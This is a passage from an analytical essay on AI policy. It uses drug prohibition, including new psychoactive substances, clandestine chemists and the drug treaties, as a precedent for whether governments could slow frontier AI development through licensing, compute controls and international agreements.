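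Better detection accounts for some of the growth. Between 2009 and 2017, 111 countries and territories reported 803 substances, and by August 2026 the number reporting had risen to 155. Late reports also increase the yearly totals. UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025) gave the total for 2024 as 688, already a record, and this was later revised to 755. Comparing a recent year with an older one is therefore risky, because the recent figure may still rise.

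Laboratories also miss many new substances. A web crawler had found 4,335 new psychoactive substances mentioned online by 2020, according to *Identifying New/Emerging Psychoactive Substances at the Time of COVID-19*. That is probably more than were actually on sale, since enthusiasts can discuss a compound that nobody is selling, but it suggests that official counts are incomplete.

The number of different substances in circulation worldwide is at or near a record, but new ones are appearing in Europe at about half the peak rate. Europe's first detections fell by almost half between 2015 and 2017, and there were 50 in 2025. Worldwide, first reports of new substances fell to their lowest level in a decade in 2022 before rising again.

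Most of these substances are slightly modified versions of well-known drugs, according to *Self-reported Subjective Effects of Analytically Confirmed New Psychoactive Substances Consumed by e-Psychonauts*. Some go back to old medical research. Nitazenes, for example, came out of a Swiss company's search for painkillers in the 1950s. The proportion that chemists copied directly from patents and papers is uncertain, and copying is hard to distinguish from new design, since a seller may take a published molecule and move one atom.

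Mephedrone, a stimulant, is an example of both copying and modification. Chemists first made it in the late 1920s for medical purposes. Sellers revived it in the 2000s, and Britain banned it in 2010 after reports of poisonings and deaths. *Synthetic Cathinones* records 26 new derivatives that replaced it, followed by another 69 between 2012 and 2015. The *European Drug Report 2026*, from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA), calls this a "reactive replacement strategy", in which producers switch to newer drugs and different raw materials to evade controls.

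Prohibition therefore probably increased the number of variants, but it gave sellers little reason to make them safer. Ross Bell, who then ran the New Zealand Drug Foundation, told Brown that an early synthetic cannabis product had sold for years without any reports of harm until officials found it too similar to THC and banned it. "We took away all the good ones and left the bad ones," he said. An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, and Bell was arguing for reform, but bans could plausibly have this effect. A clandestine seller needs a drug that works, is easy to make and isn't yet illegal, and has little reason to study its long-term effects on health.

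### How much has the law held back?

Authorised development has very probably been held back. The evidence is strongest for clinical research on banned drugs, because doctors did a great deal of it before the bans and very little afterwards. It is also strong for lawful sales, because American companies moved so quickly when a gap in hemp law opened. It is much weaker for the discovery of new and better intoxicants. Prohibition is enough to explain why few firms have tried, but nobody knows how many would have succeeded. Recreational drugs therefore plausibly meet Grace's standard of progress or uptake "drastically slower than it could be", though this is more certain for uptake than for progress.

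Clandestine development has not been held back overall, judging by the number of different substances that reach users. Some bans have worked against particular families of drugs, as China's ban on synthetic cannabinoids seems to have done in Britain, but producers have kept finding replacements. Clandestine developers rarely establish a safe dose, test for long-term harm or make every batch the same. Drug laws have prevented this slow part of development much more effectively than they have prevented the creation of new drugs.

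## How far does the case support the view that AI could be slowed?

Drug laws have kept lawful companies from developing new intoxicants but have not stopped clandestine chemists. Whether this should encourage people who want to slow AI depends mainly on who could build a dangerous system. The precedent is hopeful if only a large company could, because drug laws deter large companies more effectively than other developers, but discouraging if a small group could do it in secret.

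### Taking away the reward

Prohibition removes most of the reward for developing a drug openly, and does so in most countries at once. The most capable AI models cost far more to develop than a party pill, so a law that threatens revenue should deter AI developers even more.

Events in 2026 give some support to the view that AI could be slowed. The US government has started licensing AI releases, according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. The government at first restricted Anthropic's Fable model only for non-Americans, but Anthropic decided that the only way to comply was to block it for everyone. Like a drug company, Anthropic had too much to lose by breaking the law.

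But restricting releases removes less of the reward for developing AI than for developing drugs. A drug company earns nothing from a molecule that stays in the laboratory, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research or share it with selected customers. Posner recounts in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* that Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos, a model that can find and exploit hidden software flaws, but still gave it to more than 40 organisations. A law meant to slow development would have to cover training and internal use as well as sales.

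The Fable episode also fits Grace's argument that clumsy rules can still obstruct. The Economist complains that officials seemed to make up the rules as they went along, and a restriction aimed at foreigners stopped everyone. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas gives the more extreme example of English inventors who neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Drug law also supports Grace, since New Zealand's rule on animal evidence wrecked an approval scheme that the country's Parliament had meant to work. But clumsy rules are much less effective against people who look for gaps, as the American hemp trade showed, and AI companies can afford good lawyers to find them.

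Even a partial slowdown might be enough. Grace argues that a delay of a couple of years could be very valuable, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020. Clinical research on LSD stalled for decades, which shows that long delays are possible. But a delay in AI helps mainly if people use the time well. Grace accepts that safety research might be more productive on more advanced systems, in which case it could be better to slow down later.

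### Did countries converge on their own?

Grace also thinks countries often become cautious about the same technologies without any central agreement. Recreational drugs are a poor example of this, because UN treaties oblige most governments to control the same listed substances. Her example of human genetic modification is better. She says countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive and they haven't explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

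Drug laws offer a little evidence that countries converge beyond what the treaties require. Britain and China banned nitazenes as a class within months of each other, while the UN was still listing them one by one. Both governments were responding to similar deaths, but they had spent decades working within the same treaty system and could read each other's statutes, so they hardly decided independently.

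The treaties are more useful as evidence for people who want an explicit agreement on AI, such as the campaign group ControlAI. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a unilateral American ban on data centres and calls for an international ban on superintelligence, with checks that every country is complying. Drug control shows that rival governments can agree to prohibit a profitable trade and keep the agreement in place for generations, but not that they would do so if each feared that another might gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

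### Underground development

Opponents of AI bans sometimes cite the drug war. In one online debate about banning large training runs, a critic argued that governments can easily target AI companies with huge stocks of chips, as they can regulate large drug companies, but would struggle to find small groups improving models already public. If the ban failed, nobody could predict who would get ahead or how. The critic also pointed to cannabis, which became much stronger under prohibition because growers and smugglers wanted more effect from less weight. A limit on computing power might similarly push researchers to do more with fewer chips.

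According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. A fixed limit on computing power would then allow increasingly capable systems, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

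Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on muddling along, expects this kind of progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Clandestine drug development partly supports this, since underground chemists, who lack serious research budgets, have mostly produced small variations on known drugs. This is reassuring about AI only if small variations on today's models would not be dangerous.

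Heninger also argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Innovation needs skilled people, capital, the rule of law and a prospect of profit, all in the same place. Once a technology exists, other countries can see that it is worth having and copy the design. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by his count only two developed them independently.

Heninger does not discuss recreational drugs, which support about half of his claim. Governments discouraged authorised innovation, but they failed to stop the spread of compounds that scientists had already described, such as nitazenes. Contrary to his claim, clandestine chemists also innovated, as they did after Britain banned mephedrone. His claim seems right for innovation that needs a big laboratory and years of funding, but wrong for cheap modifications. In AI, the expensive kind of innovation includes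 training a new frontier model, while the cheap kind includes adapting a model that anyone can download.

### Could restraint fall hardest on safety?

Drug laws suppressed careful testing more than they suppressed new molecules. One reader who replied to Grace's 2026 post feared something similar for AI. The reader was confident that the US government could bury AI developers in red tape, but had no confidence that it would spare safety research, and suspected that safety work might suffer most. Nora Belrose makes a fuller version of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thinks alignment research achieved very little when capable models did not yet exist and researchers relied on theory, and she expects a pause to set the field back.

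This is the most worrying parallel with drugs, but whether it applies to AI depends on how a government restrains developers. A ban removes the reason to test a product, because nobody can legally sell it however safe it turns out to be. Pre-market approval requires developers to test a product before they can sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws on the FDA's experience to argue that this approach deserves serious consideration for frontier AI, and Posner wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines. But an AI regulator could repeat New Zealand's mistake of demanding proof that nobody can supply, since researchers may not know how to prove that a very capable system is safe. The approval requirement would then amount to a ban, which might satisfy people who think such systems are too dangerous to build.

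A halt to new training could also leave existing models available for study. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a scheme that would prohibit training above a set amount of computation but allow existing systems to keep running unless they are catastrophically dangerous. Safety researchers would still have plenty to study, but they could not test their methods on the more advanced systems that worry them most.

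### An objection with three conditions

Another reader replied to Grace that AI presents a combination of three difficulties not found in any case on her list. The reader argued that the extreme danger gets little political attention, with no scientific consensus behind it and no past disaster, that policies to stop superintelligence would impose massive economic costs, and that countries would have to coordinate quickly and globally. The reader discussed several of her examples, noting for instance that medicine had the thalidomide disaster and nuclear power had meltdowns, but did not mention recreational drugs.

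Drugs fit the objection well, because restricting them involved none of the three difficulties. Overdoses and addiction are visible, and voters have cared about them for generations. Lawmakers gave up a potentially large market, but they avoided most of the damage to existing businesses by exempting alcohol, tobacco and caffeine. Countries coordinated globally but slowly, and one that joined late could still benefit. Grace therefore can't use the drug case to answer this reader.

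The objection may be weaker than it seems. Another participant answered that a lack of salience and consensus shows only that the arguments have not won yet. They may be gaining support. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, opposes a pause but grants that at first glance the idea "is having a moment", with protests and backing from Senator Bernie Sanders. The economic cost also depends on the policy, since giving up future products is easier than shutting down existing ones, and a slowdown need not take away the models people already use. Speed is the hardest condition to dismiss, because the two main drug treaties came ten years apart, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that AI progress is sometimes much faster than the historical trend.

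Maas identifies features that helped past restraint succeed, including a long and uncertain path to a working product with nothing profitable along the way, control of the technology by a single institution, and public aversion. He thinks these are absent or weaker in AI. New recreational drugs also lacked the first two, since a chemist can sell a new stimulant soon after making it and no institution controls the field. Public aversion, backed by criminal law, was apparently enough to stop lawful companies even without those two features. This modestly supports the view that AI could be slowed, with the same qualification about clandestine developers.

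### Where drugs and AI differ

| Feature | Recreational drugs | Frontier AI | Effect on slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of production | Small laboratories | Large data centres | Easier |
| Inputs | Chemicals with many substitutes | Specialised chips from few suppliers | Easier |
| Copying | Recipes spread, but someone must make every batch | Anyone with the model file can duplicate it | Harder after release |
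| State and military interest | Slight | Strong | Harder |
| Existing users and industry | Mostly in exempt products such as alcohol | Large companies with many customers | Harder |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly users and people around them | Possibly everyone, including developers | Easier, if developers believe it |
| Harm one violator can do | Limited | Possibly catastrophic | Enforcement must be much stricter |

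AI's physical inputs are the biggest advantage for anyone trying to slow it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) identifies computing power as the main point where governments could intervene. *The Closing Window* describes a scheme in which governments would track chip production and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. Drug enforcement has never had anything comparable, because clandestine producers can switch to different raw materials when a government restricts the usual ones.

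Governments must also be willing to use this control, but US policy on chips has been unsteady. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee, reversing a short-lived ban, according to *The open weight paradox*. Drug laws have been far more stable, probably in part because few governments expect to make money from the trade they prohibit.

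Copying largely cancels the advantage once a dangerous model exists. Anyone can download, modify and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A government can seize a shipment of drugs and know that nobody will take them, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have saved. The Economist reports that China's best models are only months behind America's and that most of them are open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released another open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

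Governments could still restrict future releases, although the US withdrew a planned export rule on model weights in 2025. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wants mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Without some limit on releases, controls on large data centres might not be enough. *The Closing Window* accepts that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. Such monitoring would be much more like drug enforcement than controls on large data centres are.

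Copying can also favour restraint, because followers who depend on it slow down when the leader stops producing anything new. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country six months behind the leader that gets 81% of its initial progress from the spread of others' advances. In the model, if the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice the original gap. Clandestine chemists depend less on a leader, because they can draw on decades of old research.

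The drug precedent is weakest on rivalry between states, because a rival's new intoxicant has never threatened a country's survival and forced it to legalise the drug. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a new technology merely opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through". His main example is Japan, whose rulers gathered its gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. The policy lasted roughly 200 years, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and Japan had to modernise.

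Grace doubts that AI is really an arms race of this kind, and uses a simple game to show why. Two sides each have ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, a side that builds alone takes everything the other has, and if anyone builds there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. A side that builds alone can expect to lose one unit, so it should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. But if the other side is building, a side loses ten units by staying out and an average of six by joining in. Each side therefore does best by copying the other, and mutual restraint can last if each expects the other to hold back. If the chance of disaster were much lower, building would be the better choice whatever the other side did. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous governments think AI is, and they cannot learn that from drug policy.

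*Agreements Have a Clock* also concludes that mutual restraint can benefit both countries, but only while each would still have time to respond if the other secretly advanced. Drug treaties can work even if detection is slow, because a country that finds a hidden laboratory a year late has suffered no strategic defeat.

AI is harder to restrain because it already has an industry, but restraint may still be possible. Congress did vote against the hemp industry, though it may still reverse that decision. AI companies have more money at stake than hemp companies and can also appeal to national security.

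AI developers' own exposure to the harm could help slow AI. People who make dangerous drugs can avoid taking them, but people who build an AI that kills everyone would die too. Grace compares this with eating sand, which people avoid without a treaty because they know it is bad for them. If developers were convinced of the danger, self-interest would provide much of the restraint that police provide in drug control. However, many are not convinced, or think the risk is small enough to accept.

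The last difference makes partial success much less reassuring for AI than for drugs. A drug seller who evades the law harms some customers, so a law that stopped nineteen sellers in twenty would be a great success. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and therefore calls for global enforcement. Stopping nineteen AI projects in twenty would still delay superintelligence if the remaining project had too few chips to build it soon. If that project had enough chips, the ban's main effect would be to determine who built superintelligence first.
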